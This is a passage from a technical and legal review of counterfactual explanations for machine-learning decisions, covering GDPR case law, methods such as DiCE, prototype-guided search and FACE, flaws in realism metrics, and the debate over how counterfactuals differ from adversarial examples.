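This is the closest the Court has come to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it didn't require them. It left the Austrian judges to decide what CK should receive. It didn't say which data to vary, how many variations to report or whether they should be the smallest that change the decision. A statement that a slightly higher income would have raised her score by two points might also fit the Court's wording. A counterfactual that mentions only income may not tell her which other data the company used.

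Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's adviser, had asked for more in his opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He wanted companies to describe their method, their criteria and the weight of each criterion in enough detail for the person affected to check that the result follows from them. A single counterfactual would not allow that check.

Later developments have been more about access to explanations than about their form. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Court ruled on 19 March 2026 in Case C-526/24 that a company can refuse even a person's first Article 15 request if it is abusive. The case was about a newsletter subscription, but CK's right to an explanation comes from the same article.

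The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they would replace Article 22's prohibition on fully automated decisions, which has limited exceptions, with something weaker. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, circulated a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. The Council was working on a second compromise in April. Liberties, another campaign group, warns that the proposed changes to Article 12 would make it harder for people to get their data from companies.

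### Who chooses the counterfactual

If the law doesn't specify which variation to use, the company chooses. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan had already argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that this choice is much harder than it appears and gives the company much more power than it appears to.

Their first objection is that people change their lives through actions, which rarely change only one feature. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, to five times her years in her job, and lends at 55 or more. An applicant with an income of 35 and three years in her job scores 50. The lender tells her that an income of 40 would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays 42, her years in the job fall to zero, and her score drops to 42. If she had stayed another year and received a rise of 1, she would have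 scored 56. The explanation was correct, but it did not include a warning to keep her job.

Barocas and colleagues also object to scaling by the training data. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income may be equivalent to a year of employment, while in a competitor's data the equivalent is $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations, and neither figure measures how hard it is for her to earn more. The difficulty of a change also varies from person to person, so no single set of weights suits everyone.

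Searching for easy changes can also hide the main reason for a decision. If a decision depended largely on race, a counterfactual about income could lead the applicant to think that she controlled the outcome. US credit law instead requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with the average of other applicants, which tends to identify her greatest weaknesses rather than the smallest change that would get her approved.

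Whoever chooses the explanation can also abuse that power. A lender that offers loans at several interest rates must decide which loan the explanation describes, and could pick the most profitable one. The applicant may never learn that a different change would have qualified her for a cheaper loan.

Treating features as independent is less of a problem when people contest a decision than when they try to change their circumstances. Wachter and colleagues defended it partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the applicant's years of employment stay the same. Wachter and colleagues also allowed for counterfactuals that change income and career together, though someone still has to know which features change together.

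Barocas and colleagues propose that companies at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client, and studying how people use explanations. Tailoring the advice to each applicant would require the lender to know about her health, family and plans, which creates a privacy problem.

### Offering several answers

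Another reply is to let the applicant choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a method called DiCE that searches for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises

average loss + λ₁ · average distance from x − λ₂ · diversity.

The loss is zero once the score is safely past the threshold, which avoids a pull towards an unnecessarily distant target. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so moving them further apart soon adds little. Users can also limit a feature's range or keep it fixed.

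Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, with 500 inputs from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten per input. Random restarts, the approach Wachter and colleagues had used, did much worse on the bail data, where most of the ten were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as diverse as those from other methods on continuous features, but they lay farther from the original input.

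A varied set of counterfactuals can reveal things that a single one would miss. The bail model predicted that one defendant would reoffend. One counterfactual changed only her race, from African-American to Caucasian. Another reduced her prior offences from ten to nine and her charge from a felony to a misdemeanour. She couldn't act on either, but the first would interest anyone checking the model for bias.

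A diverse set of suggestions can still include impossible ones. On the income data, nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed a person's education, and more than a third of those changes were infeasible. Most of the infeasible changes raised the person's degree without raising their age. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases afterwards with user-supplied rules, so the method still depends on someone knowing how the features are connected.

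DiCE's developers did not test whether people understand a model better with several counterfactuals. As a stand-in for people, they trained a very simple classifier on each set of counterfactuals and checked how well it predicted the original model's decisions for inputs near the original one. It often did better than LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around the input. But sets generated without the diversity term did about as well on three of the four datasets, so this test gives little evidence that diversity itself improves understanding. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still recommends DiCE for finance and healthcare.

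Another obstacle, according to Barocas and colleagues, is that an outsider can reconstruct the model from enough answers. In the lending example, the applicant could get the loan with an income of 40 and three years in her job, or with an income of 35 and four years. If she knows the boundary is a straight line, those two answers are enough to work out all of it. Real models have more features and curved boundaries, so reconstructing them takes more answers, but a company that wants to protect its model still has a reason to give as few answers as it can.

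## 2018–2019: guiding the search towards a prototype

The sum that Wachter and colleagues minimised has no term that favours realistic results. Over the next two years, researchers added one term that penalises edited inputs unlike the training data and another that pulls them towards a typical example of a different class.

### A penalty for unfamiliar images

Doctors often justify a diagnosis partly by what they did not find. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu, not pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier's decisions the same way in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). They call a missing feature a "pertinent negative" if adding it would change the class. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the 3 into a 5.

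Their search allows only additions to the input, and it minimises

c · L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

L_pred is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, with a floor at −κ. When κ = 0, the usual setting, scores of 0.7 and 0.2 give a value of 0.5. If the edit changes them to 0.4 and 0.5, the value is 0, and moving the scores further apart does not lower it. The next two terms measure the size of the edit, one by the sum of the absolute changes and the other by the edit's squared length.

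In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an input into a short representation and whose decoder rebuilds the input from it. The rebuilding error is usually large for unfamiliar images, and some anomaly detectors use it as their score.

On handwritten digits, the extra term made the added strokes bolder. For example, the line that turns a 4 into a 9 became much more pronounced. Dhurandhar and colleagues judged this from example pictures.

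Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts at a large corporation to review explanations for 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the explanation was that the vendor did not appear on any list of forbidden parties, and the expert agreed that such a listing would have blocked the invoice. The experts accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7% of the invoices. This is good evidence that people find explanations of this form reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether the autoencoder helped. They ran the invoice searches without one because they considered every combination of invoice features realistic.

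The penalty's main weakness is that the autoencoder is trained on all classes at once. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows a handwritten 5 that the search edited until the classifier labelled it a 3. The autoencoder reconstructs the edited image as a clear 5. An image that still looks like a 5 is quite similar to the training images, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

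In another of their examples, a model values a house below £500,000 but would value it above that if it had more bedrooms. With the extra bedrooms, the house would still be fairly ordinary among houses in general, but its floor area would be too small for a typical house in the higher price range. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar inputs without indicating which familiar ones the search should move towards.

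### Adding a prototype

Van Looveren and Klaise, who worked at the London company Seldon Technologies, kept all these terms and added one more:

c · L_pred + β · L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto.

L₁ and L₂ are the two measures of size, and L_AE is the reconstruction penalty, including its weight γ. The new term is

L_proto = θ · ‖ENC(x + δ) − proto‖²,

where ENC is the encoder half of the autoencoder and proto is the prototype of another class. The method works as follows:

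1. Run the classifier on a sample of training data and group the examples by the class that it assigns to them, whatever their true labels.
2. Encode the examples and the input x.
3. In each class other than the input's own, take the K examples whose representations are nearest to ENC(x). The average of these K representations is that class's prototype.
4. Choose the class whose prototype is nearest to ENC(x).
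5. Search for the edit δ that minimises the sum above.

The prototype is therefore an average of the examples most like the input, and two inputs can have different prototypes for the same class. The choice of K can change the target class. Suppose each representation is a single number and the input's representation is 0. Class A has examples at 2, 4 and 12, and class B has examples at 4, 5 and 6. With K = 2, the prototype is 3 for A and 4.5 for B, so the search moves towards A. With K = 3, it is 6 for A and 5 for B, so the search moves towards B.

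Van Looveren and Klaise used K = 5 for their main test on digits. They found that realism improved at first as K grew, because the prototype included examples further from the boundary with the original class. Realism worsened when the prototype averaged the whole class, which includes examples close to other classes.

The user can also choose the target class. *Counterfactuals Guided by Prototypes*, the documentation for the method in the Alibi software library, notes that the nearest prototype to a handwritten 9 is a 4, but a user can ask for a 7 instead. Users can also set a minimum "trust score", which is the counterfactual's distance from the old class's prototype divided by its distance from the new one. A counterfactual at distance 6 from the old prototype and 3 from the new one has a trust score of 2. The default minimum of 0 excludes no counterfactuals.

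Later methods reused these ideas. For instance, *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023) uses the same prototype loss and rule for choosing the nearest class.

### A worked example: how hard to pull

The weight θ controls the trade-off between a small edit and a typical result. Suppose the representation is the input itself, the input is (3, 4), the prototype p is (0, 0), and the detector accepts anything within distance 1 of p. The input is at distance √(9 + 16) = 5 from p, so the detector rejects it.

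Keep only the squared length of the edit and the prototype term:

‖δ‖² + θ‖x + δ − p‖².

At the minimum, the derivative is zero, which gives δ + θ(x + δ − p) = 0. Since δ = (x + δ − p) − (x − p), this becomes

x + δ − p = (x − p) / (1 + θ).

The edit moves the input straight towards the prototype and leaves a distance of 5 / (1 + θ).

| θ | Edited input | Length of edit | Distance left | Decision |
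|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 2.5 | Rejected |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 1 | On the boundary |
| 9 | (0.3, 0.4) | 4.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |

With θ = 1, the pull is too weak and the search fails. With θ = 4, the search finds the shortest edit that could work. With θ = 9, the edit is longer than necessary, but the result is more typical of accepted inputs. The edit of length 4 is better for someone who wants to know the smallest change that would have been enough. The longer edit better shows what the detector normally accepts, but it overstates how much was wrong with the input.

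The effect of a given θ depends on the scale of the representation. If the encoder halved every number, squared distances would be a quarter as large, and θ would have to be 16 to reach the boundary. Van Looveren and Klaise set θ to 200 for digits, or to 100 when they also used the reconstruction penalty.

Their actual search records every point along the way that gets a different class and returns the one with the smallest edit, rather than simply returning the minimum. In the example with θ = 9, plain gradient steps of size 0.01 reduce the distance from 5 to 4.1, then to 3.38, and reach 0.98 at the tenth step. Later steps approach 0.5 but require larger edits, so the search would return the tenth point, which is barely inside the boundary. With θ = 19, the distance falls to 0.87 in four steps.

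So a larger θ makes the search faster without necessarily making the result much more typical. That may be why values from 10 to 200 worked well in one of their tests. In a real network, θ also affects the direction of the edit, because the shortest way across the boundary usually differs from the way to the prototype.

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice to the user. Its method, LAPACE, trains a generative model that learns several prototypes for each class. It then draws a straight line from the input's representation to each prototype of the wanted class and decodes the points along it. In the example above, the line would cross the boundary four fifths of the way along.

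Jiang and colleagues tested this on four datasets about credit, wine, income and reoffending. Points further along the line were more plausible but required larger edits. At the end of the line, every input gets the same set of prototypes, so a rejected applicant sees what accepted applicants look like but learns nothing specific to her case.

### Keeping the edit sparse

The searches by Dhurandhar and colleagues and by Van Looveren and Klaise handle the L₁ term separately. They first take a step that lowers the sum of the other terms. Then they move each entry of δ towards zero by β, or set it to zero if its absolute value is at most β. With β = 0.1, an edit of (0.35, −0.15, 0.04) becomes (0.25, −0.05, 0).

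An unchanged pixel therefore stays unchanged unless a single step would move it by more than 0.1, a tenth of the full brightness range. This removes the faint changes that would otherwise spread over the whole image, but β and the step size then together determine which features appear in the explanation.

A search can't move a tenth of the way from one category to another, as it would need to for a feature such as education level. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore place the categories on a number line, search along the line, and map the result back to the nearest category. One way to set the distances is to compare the model's predictions for each category. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60% of people with a master's degree, 50% with a bachelor's degree and 10% of those who left school early. Adding the differences for high and low income puts the two degrees 0.2 apart, and the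 master's degree and leaving school early 1.0 apart. The other way is to compare the values of the remaining features in each category. On US census data, this put the levels of education in a sensible order.

### Searching with less information

The method can also run without an encoder. It then stores the examples of each class in a k-d tree, which makes it quick to find a point's nearest neighbours. It looks up the k-th nearest example in every other class and uses the closest of these as the prototype. This version measures distance in the original features, as in the worked example, and its prototype is a real training example instead of an average.

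A bigger saving is possible when the classifier only returns predictions, because the search then has to estimate how each feature affects L_pred by nudging that feature up and down and comparing the results. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, this takes 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 model calls per step.

Van Looveren and Klaise avoid these calls by dropping L_pred. The prototype term already pulls the input towards another class, and the user has the encoder needed to compute its gradient. The search then needs only one model call per step, to check whether the class has changed. In their test, 100 steps took 0.53 seconds instead of 54.64.

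The drawback of omitting L_pred is that the classifier then affects the explanation only by labelling the examples behind the prototypes and determining which edited inputs have changed class. The search therefore follows the same path for any two classifiers that label the sample the same way, even if they respond to quite different features.

### What the experiments found

To measure whether a counterfactual x′ looks like its new class, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores, IM1 and IM2. Both use autoencoders that each learned from a single class. Write AE_new for the autoencoder of the new class, AE_old for that of the original class and AE_all for one that learned from every class. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

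IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁.

Lower is better for both IM1 and IM2. IM1 is below 1 if the new class's autoencoder reconstructs the image better than the old class's. IM2 is low if the new class's autoencoder and the general one produce nearly the same reconstruction.

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Van Looveren and Klaise took 50 test images of each digit and ran each search three times per image, giving 1,500 counterfactuals for each combination of terms. The classifier was 98.6% accurate. All the searches in the table used L₁ and L₂.

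| Other terms | Steps | Seconds | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_pred | 5,158 | 13.06 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| L_pred, L_AE | 2,380 | 8.40 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| L_pred, L_proto | 835 | 3.06 | 1.16 | **1.09** |
| L_pred, L_AE, L_proto | **497** | 2.31 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| L_proto | 777 | **1.93** | **1.10** | 1.10 |
| L_AE, L_proto | 1,116 | 4.01 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

Adding the prototype term to the simplest search cut the number of steps from 5,158 to 835 and IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16. Finding a suitable weight c took up most of the time in the simplest search. If c is too small, the shrinkage cancels the edit, and if it is too large, the edit is no longer sparse. Pulling the edit towards a prototype makes the search depend less on c.

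The prototype term improved both scores more than the reconstruction penalty did, but combining them gave slightly worse scores than using the prototype term alone. The simplest search produced the sparsest edits, as expected, because apart from changing the class it minimised only the size of the edit.

Average IM1 stayed above 1 in every row, so even with a prototype, many of the edited digits probably still resembled their old class at least as much as their new one.

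Van Looveren and Klaise also ran a statistical test of whether the counterfactuals in each class resembled real images of that class. For the classes with enough examples, the test mostly rejected the counterfactuals from the two searches without a prototype term. But the simplest search seemed to do well when they pooled the classes, because its edited images still looked like ordinary digits, though not the digits the classifier labelled them as.

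In this test, 2,819 of 5,377 counterfactuals were eights when the search used the reconstruction penalty and no prototype, compared with 606 of 5,206 when it used the prototype term instead. Hardly any digits became ones with either search.

The second test used a network that classified breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 features of their cell nuclei. The search used k-d trees instead of an encoder.

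| Other terms | Steps | Seconds | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_pred | 2,752 | 2.68 | 2.07 | 7.65 |
| L_pred, L_proto | 253 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| L_proto | **182** | **0.22** | **0.88** | **1.41** |

The improvement looks larger than on digits, but it comes from only 19 tumours, with five searches for each. The data describe each property, such as radius, by its mean, error and worst value. Here too, the prototype made the edits less sparse, because they more often changed several values of the same property together. If the worst radius rises, the mean radius should usually rise as well, so the sparsest edit may describe cells that don't exist.

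### Problems with IM1 and IM2

The evidence that prototypes produce more realistic results relies heavily on IM1 and IM2, and later researchers found problems with both. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) gave the scores an easy test by comparing real MNIST digits with random images from EMNIST, which also contains handwritten letters. IM1 distinguished the two groups, but IM2 did not differ significantly between them, so Schut and colleagues stopped using it.

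*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) reports a case where an almost completely black image had a better IM2 score than a recognisable eight. An image with little in it is easy to reconstruct, so a method can improve its IM2 score by removing information.

IM2 also depends on the scale used for pixel brightness. Van Looveren and Klaise used −0.5 to 0.5, but others use 0 to 1. The denominator of IM2 is the sum of the absolute pixel values, which for a completely black image is 392 on the first scale and 0 on the second. When Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same prototype-guided counterfactuals on both scales, with new autoencoders for each, IM2 × 100 rose from 0.53 to 1.94. The methods ranked in the same order on both scales, but comparing results from papers that use different scales could reverse that order.

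IM1 is better but still unreliable. Schut and colleagues also tested JSMA, an adversarial attack that changes the most influential pixels. On digits, its average IM1 was 1.11, against 1.12 for the prototype search, even though its edits were less than a third as large. So a search designed to produce realistic digits scored no better than one designed to fool the classifier. Schut and colleagues' test was harder than the original one, because they chose the target class at random from a list of reasonable options instead of using the nearest class.

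They also failed to reproduce the breast cancer result. With the original code and settings, they got an IM1 of 2.81, where Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.94. Reducing their test from 100 tumours to 19, as in the original, did not resolve the difference.

The digit result has held up better. In *DA-DGCEx*, Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021) ran the search with all its terms on 10,000 test digits and got an average IM1 of 1.20, almost the same as the original 1.21. But they also found pairs of counterfactuals in which the less realistic image had a much lower IM1. Each search took 17.4 seconds, while a network they trained to produce counterfactuals directly took 0.14 seconds and averaged an IM1 of 1.21.

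IM1 seems to be of little use on photographs of faces. Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods and found average scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03. The method with the worst score was based on a generative model, and they considered its pictures clearly the most realistic.

They proposed showing each counterfactual to a second classifier trained separately on the same task. If the edit only exploits a quirk of the first classifier, the second should often disagree. On MNIST, the second classifier agreed with 93% of the generative method's counterfactuals, 73% of those from a plain search like Wachter and colleagues', and only 38% of the prototype-guided ones. On the other brightness scale, agreement fell to 48% for the plain search but hardly changed for the prototype-guided search.

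This is the strongest evidence against the prototype search. The low agreement may arise because the search returns the smallest successful edit. The edited input may lie only just past the first classifier's boundary, where a second classifier can easily disagree. If so, the problem is more that the search stops too early than that it is pulled towards the prototype. Agreement with a second classifier is also an imperfect test of an explanation. If the first classifier relies on a quirk, a faithful explanation should reveal it, and the second classifier's disagreement would then be correct.

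### The encoder belongs to another model

The encoder in this method comes from an autoencoder trained to rebuild images, not from the classifier, so its representation has to retain visible details such as the position and thickness of strokes. A classifier's inner layers can discard any detail that doesn't help to separate the classes. Moving an image towards a prototype in the autoencoder's representation should therefore produce visible changes, but some of them may be irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

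Hvilshøj and colleagues tested for irrelevant changes with a dataset called FakeMNIST. They gave handwritten digits random labels and marked each label with a dot in the top left corner, so the digit itself had no connection with the label. An ideal counterfactual would move the dot and leave the digit unchanged. The prototype search also changed the digit, but the encoder can't be the only cause, because the plain search did the same and uses no autoencoder. The generative method, which used a single network both to classify images and to produce the counterfactuals, left the digit unchanged. The comparison is not exact, because the other two methods explained a different classifier.

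*Latent-CF* (2020) relies on the autoencoder even more. It edits the representation instead of the pixels and decodes the result, so every candidate is an image the decoder can produce.

Suppose a detector accepts inputs that are close enough to a prototype in one of its layers. If the search uses that layer as the encoder, L_proto is the detector's squared distance multiplied by θ, as in the worked example. Every step that lowers L_proto then brings the input closer to acceptance, so the search doesn't need L_pred. With a separate autoencoder, an edit could bring the input closer to the autoencoder's prototype while the detector's distance stayed the same or grew.

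One disadvantage is that the user needs access to the detector's inner layers. If the detector is closed but returns its distance, the search has to estimate the slope by changing every pixel slightly, so dropping L_pred no longer avoids the 1,568 calls per step. Another disadvantage is that in ordinary networks, imperceptible edits can make an input's representation match almost any other, so the result may look exactly like the rejected input. The autoencoder gives some protection against this, but it adds another model's knowledge to the explanation.

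Several later methods place prototypes or counterfactuals in the classifier's own representation. *Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) gives each class several prototypes there and uses them to measure how far apart two classes are. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) builds a classifier that uses prototypes in a representation from which it can also generate images. The boundary in that representation is linear, so a formula gives the counterfactual without a search. But this explains only the new classifier, so it can't be used to explain a detector already in use. Altmeyer and colleagues' training method has a similar limitation, because it changes the model to make its representations fit plausible counterfactuals.

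*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) suggests two measurements in an existing model's representation. The first is the distance to the decision boundary, which affects how easily the prediction changes. The second is the distance to the k-th nearest example of the target class. If the boundary is close but the examples are far away, a short edit may change the class without producing a typical example of it.

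Schut and colleagues searched without an autoencoder or a prototype. They changed one pixel at a time until an ensemble of 50 networks assigned the image to the target class with 99% confidence. Separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, so high average confidence should indicate a familiar one. The edited digits had an average IM1 of 0.98, better than the prototype search's 1.12, and the edits were somewhat smaller. However, the method works only if the classifier is less certain about unfamiliar inputs. On the breast cancer data, a single ordinary network was about as certain about random numbers as about real tumours, while an ensemble with adversarial training clearly separated the two.

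## 2019–2022: counterfactuals that fool the model or rest on no data

A counterfactual search returns an input that the model accepts, whether or not the model has a good reason to accept it. Once such searches became common, researchers described two kinds of bad result. Some counterfactuals lie in regions where the model had no training data, and others are hard to tell apart from the edits attackers use to fool classifiers.

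### Acceptance with no examples behind it

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and some of those assignments are accidents of training. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, demonstrated this with two interlocking crescents of points, one red and one blue. They trained a simple classifier, a vote among three decision trees, which classified 98% of new points correctly. But it also labeled a small square inside the blue region red, although no red training point lay there. When they ran a published counterfactual search from a nearby blue point, the search ended in that square.

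Laugel and colleagues consider such a result useless as an explanation and possibly dangerous. In their example, a doctor's diagnostic tool produces an explanation based on a case unlike any on medical record.

They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified training example and the model assigns the same class to every point on the path. Suppose a detector uses one feature and accepts values from 4 to 5 and values of 8 or more. The accepted training examples are at 9, 10 and 12, and the rejected input is 3. The smallest edit raises the value to 4, but every path from 4 to 9 crosses the rejected values between 5 and 8, so this counterfactual is unjustified. The nearest justified one is 8, which takes an edit of 5 instead of 1.

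With more features, nobody can check every path, so Laugel and colleagues approximate paths with chains of sampled points:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, and take the ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly from the ball and keep those that the model puts in that class.
3. Link any two kept points that are less than a small distance ε apart. A point is justified if a chain of links joins it to the training example.
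4. If some groups of points remain unconnected, widen the area to the next nearest training example, and continue until each group either connects or stops growing.

In the one-feature example, the ball runs from −3 to 9. Half of the accepted values in the ball, those from 4 to 5, are unjustified. The choice of ε matters because an ε of 4 would let the chain jump from 5 to 8 over the rejected values.

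Laugel and colleagues ran the test on four small datasets, mostly using a classifier that takes a vote among 200 decision trees. They then tried three published counterfactual methods on the inputs at highest risk, where more than a quarter of the sampled points were unjustified.

| Data and model | Inputs with an unjustified region nearby | Justified counterfactuals for high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|
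| Iris flowers, trees | 41% | 63–70% |
| Crescents, trees | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, trees | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, trees | 81% | 94–98% |

Unjustified regions were common, but the searches ended in them less often. On the reoffending data, four in five people had such a region nearby, yet at most 6% of the counterfactuals were unjustified, even for the people at highest risk. The worst failure rate, 37%, is based on few cases, because the iris data cover only 150 flowers.

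Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest counterfactual, did worst. The other two methods did at least as well on every dataset. One of them looks for inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, which tend to lie farther away. In a follow-up, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019), the same researchers found that less local explanations reduce the risk and that the choice of learning algorithm affects it heavily. As with the pull towards a prototype, the edit is longer but the result is better supported.

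Some models, such as linear classifiers, pass the test automatically because each side of a straight boundary is a single connected region. But the two-feature detector from earlier, which accepts (a, b) when 3a + 4b ≥ 10, also accepts (0, 1000), and a straight line within the accepted region joins that point to every accepted example. The test therefore finds isolated regions but doesn't measure how far a counterfactual is from real data.

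A detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance of a stored training example also passes, since the straight line from an accepted input to that example stays within that distance. If the distance is measured between representations, this doesn't guarantee anything about how the image looks.

### FACE: staying where the data are dense

A counterfactual can also be useless to an applicant even when it lies among many real examples. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) describe a lender that tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double her salary. Many accepted applicants may earn that much, but she probably can't without first gaining skills. Poyiadzi and colleagues want the data to be dense, with many similar training examples, both at the counterfactual and along the route to it.

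Their method, FACE, treats the training examples as places on a map. It links two examples if they are close enough and the user's rules allow the change. A rule might forbid a change of sex, for instance, or a fall in age. In their experiments on toy data, the cost of a link was

−log(density at the midpoint) × distance.

A path can end at any training example that the model puts in the wanted class with enough confidence, 75% or more in those experiments. The user can also require a minimum data density at the endpoint. A standard route-finding algorithm then returns the path with the lowest total weight.

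Suppose a direct link has length 2 and a density of 0.01 at its midpoint. Its weight is −ln(0.01) × 2 ≈ 9.2. A detour has two links, each with length 1.5 and a density of 0.5 at its midpoint, so its total weight is −ln(0.5) × 3 ≈ 2.1. FACE selects the detour even though it is 50% longer.

Every counterfactual from FACE is a real training example. If the model classifies that example correctly, the example passes Laugel and colleagues' test because it needs no path to another training example.

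The evidence that FACE works is thin. Poyiadzi and colleagues tried it on an artificial dataset with two features and on two handwritten zeros, which FACE turned into eights by way of other zeros. On the artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual, moderate settings produced good ones, and loose settings produced bad ones. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears, but they don't report how often this produces a good one.

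They also left open whether FACE's routes match the changes that people actually make. This is a serious gap, because most datasets record each person only once. A dense route shows that people exist at every stage along it, but nobody in the data may have moved from one stage to the next. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, still write that methods producing realistic counterfactuals with small edits often suggest changes nobody could make. Their own method uses rules from experts and causal relations inferred from the data.

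*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that one widely available version of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of examples, so the researchers could use only part of their data. With 50,000 examples, the table of links would have 2.5 billion entries. A route made of real examples may also expose other people's records. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) reduces the exposure of both users' data and the model by using only local information at each step.

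A more basic difficulty with rejected inputs is that FACE needs the input to have close neighbours, and an out-of-distribution input has none. FACE might find a route from a smudged sign to a clear one through slightly less smudged signs, if the training data contain them, but there is no such route from a photograph of a kangaroo to a road sign. The method therefore suits ambiguous inputs much better than novel ones.

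### The same search under two names

Requiring counterfactuals to be connected to real data does not rule out adversarial examples. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to pass their test. For example, a photograph that the model labels "ostrich" after a tiny edit may still be connected to real photographs of ostriches by a long chain of images that all get the same label.

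Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically the same. Both solve the same kind of problem, finding the closest input that gets a different class, whichever measure of distance is used. They therefore ask why people regard one solution as an explanation and the other as a malfunction.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons Wachter and colleagues gave for distinguishing adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, which were that adversarial examples spread tiny changes over many features and that they do not represent a possible world. They cite experiments in which changing one pixel was enough to make a network misclassify most images. A one-pixel edit is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they still fool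 networks after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera, and people can plant them on purpose.

Their own answer is that the difference lies in what the edited features mean. An applicant knows what income is, and even a counterfactual that changed her race would teach her something, if only that the decision was indefensible. But being told that a picture would have had a different label if one pixel had been redder helps no one.

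On this view, explaining an image classifier requires features that mean something to people. Browne and Swift imagine an inner neuron that responds to hubcaps, and an explanation that the network would have classified the image as "car" instead of "building" if this neuron's activation had been 0.87 instead of 0.32. But few neurons respond to only one kind of object, and Browne and Swift mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

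However, Browne and Swift underrate pictures as explanations. When a search turns a 4 into a 9 by adding a bar, people see the bar as a whole, although no single pixel in it means anything. Whether the changes add up to something recognisable seems to matter more than whether each feature has a name.

### Freiesleben's reply

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that the two can't be identical, because a model can have counterfactuals without having adversarial examples. A classifier that gave the right answer for every image that has one would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. A search could still turn a 3 into the most similar 9, and that 9 would be a counterfactual.

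His definition therefore requires that the model get an adversarial example wrong, whereas the model may get a counterfactual right or wrong. He adds, as a less important difference, that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different class, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

Explanations should use small edits because larger ones can include irrelevant changes. Suppose a lender's model ignores gender and an applicant needs another £5,000 of income to be accepted. The model would also accept the applicant if both their income and gender changed, but an explanation that mentioned both would wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

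Freiesleben also gives a counterexample to Browne and Swift, in which an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is a feature anyone can understand, but lying about it still fools the lender's model, so adversarial examples can involve meaningful features.

He explains that searches on images often end in errors because training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart within it. The nearest image with a different label is therefore probably unlike any the network was trained on, and the network's answers for such images are unreliable. Tables of personal data usually have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and models handle unfamiliar combinations of these features better.

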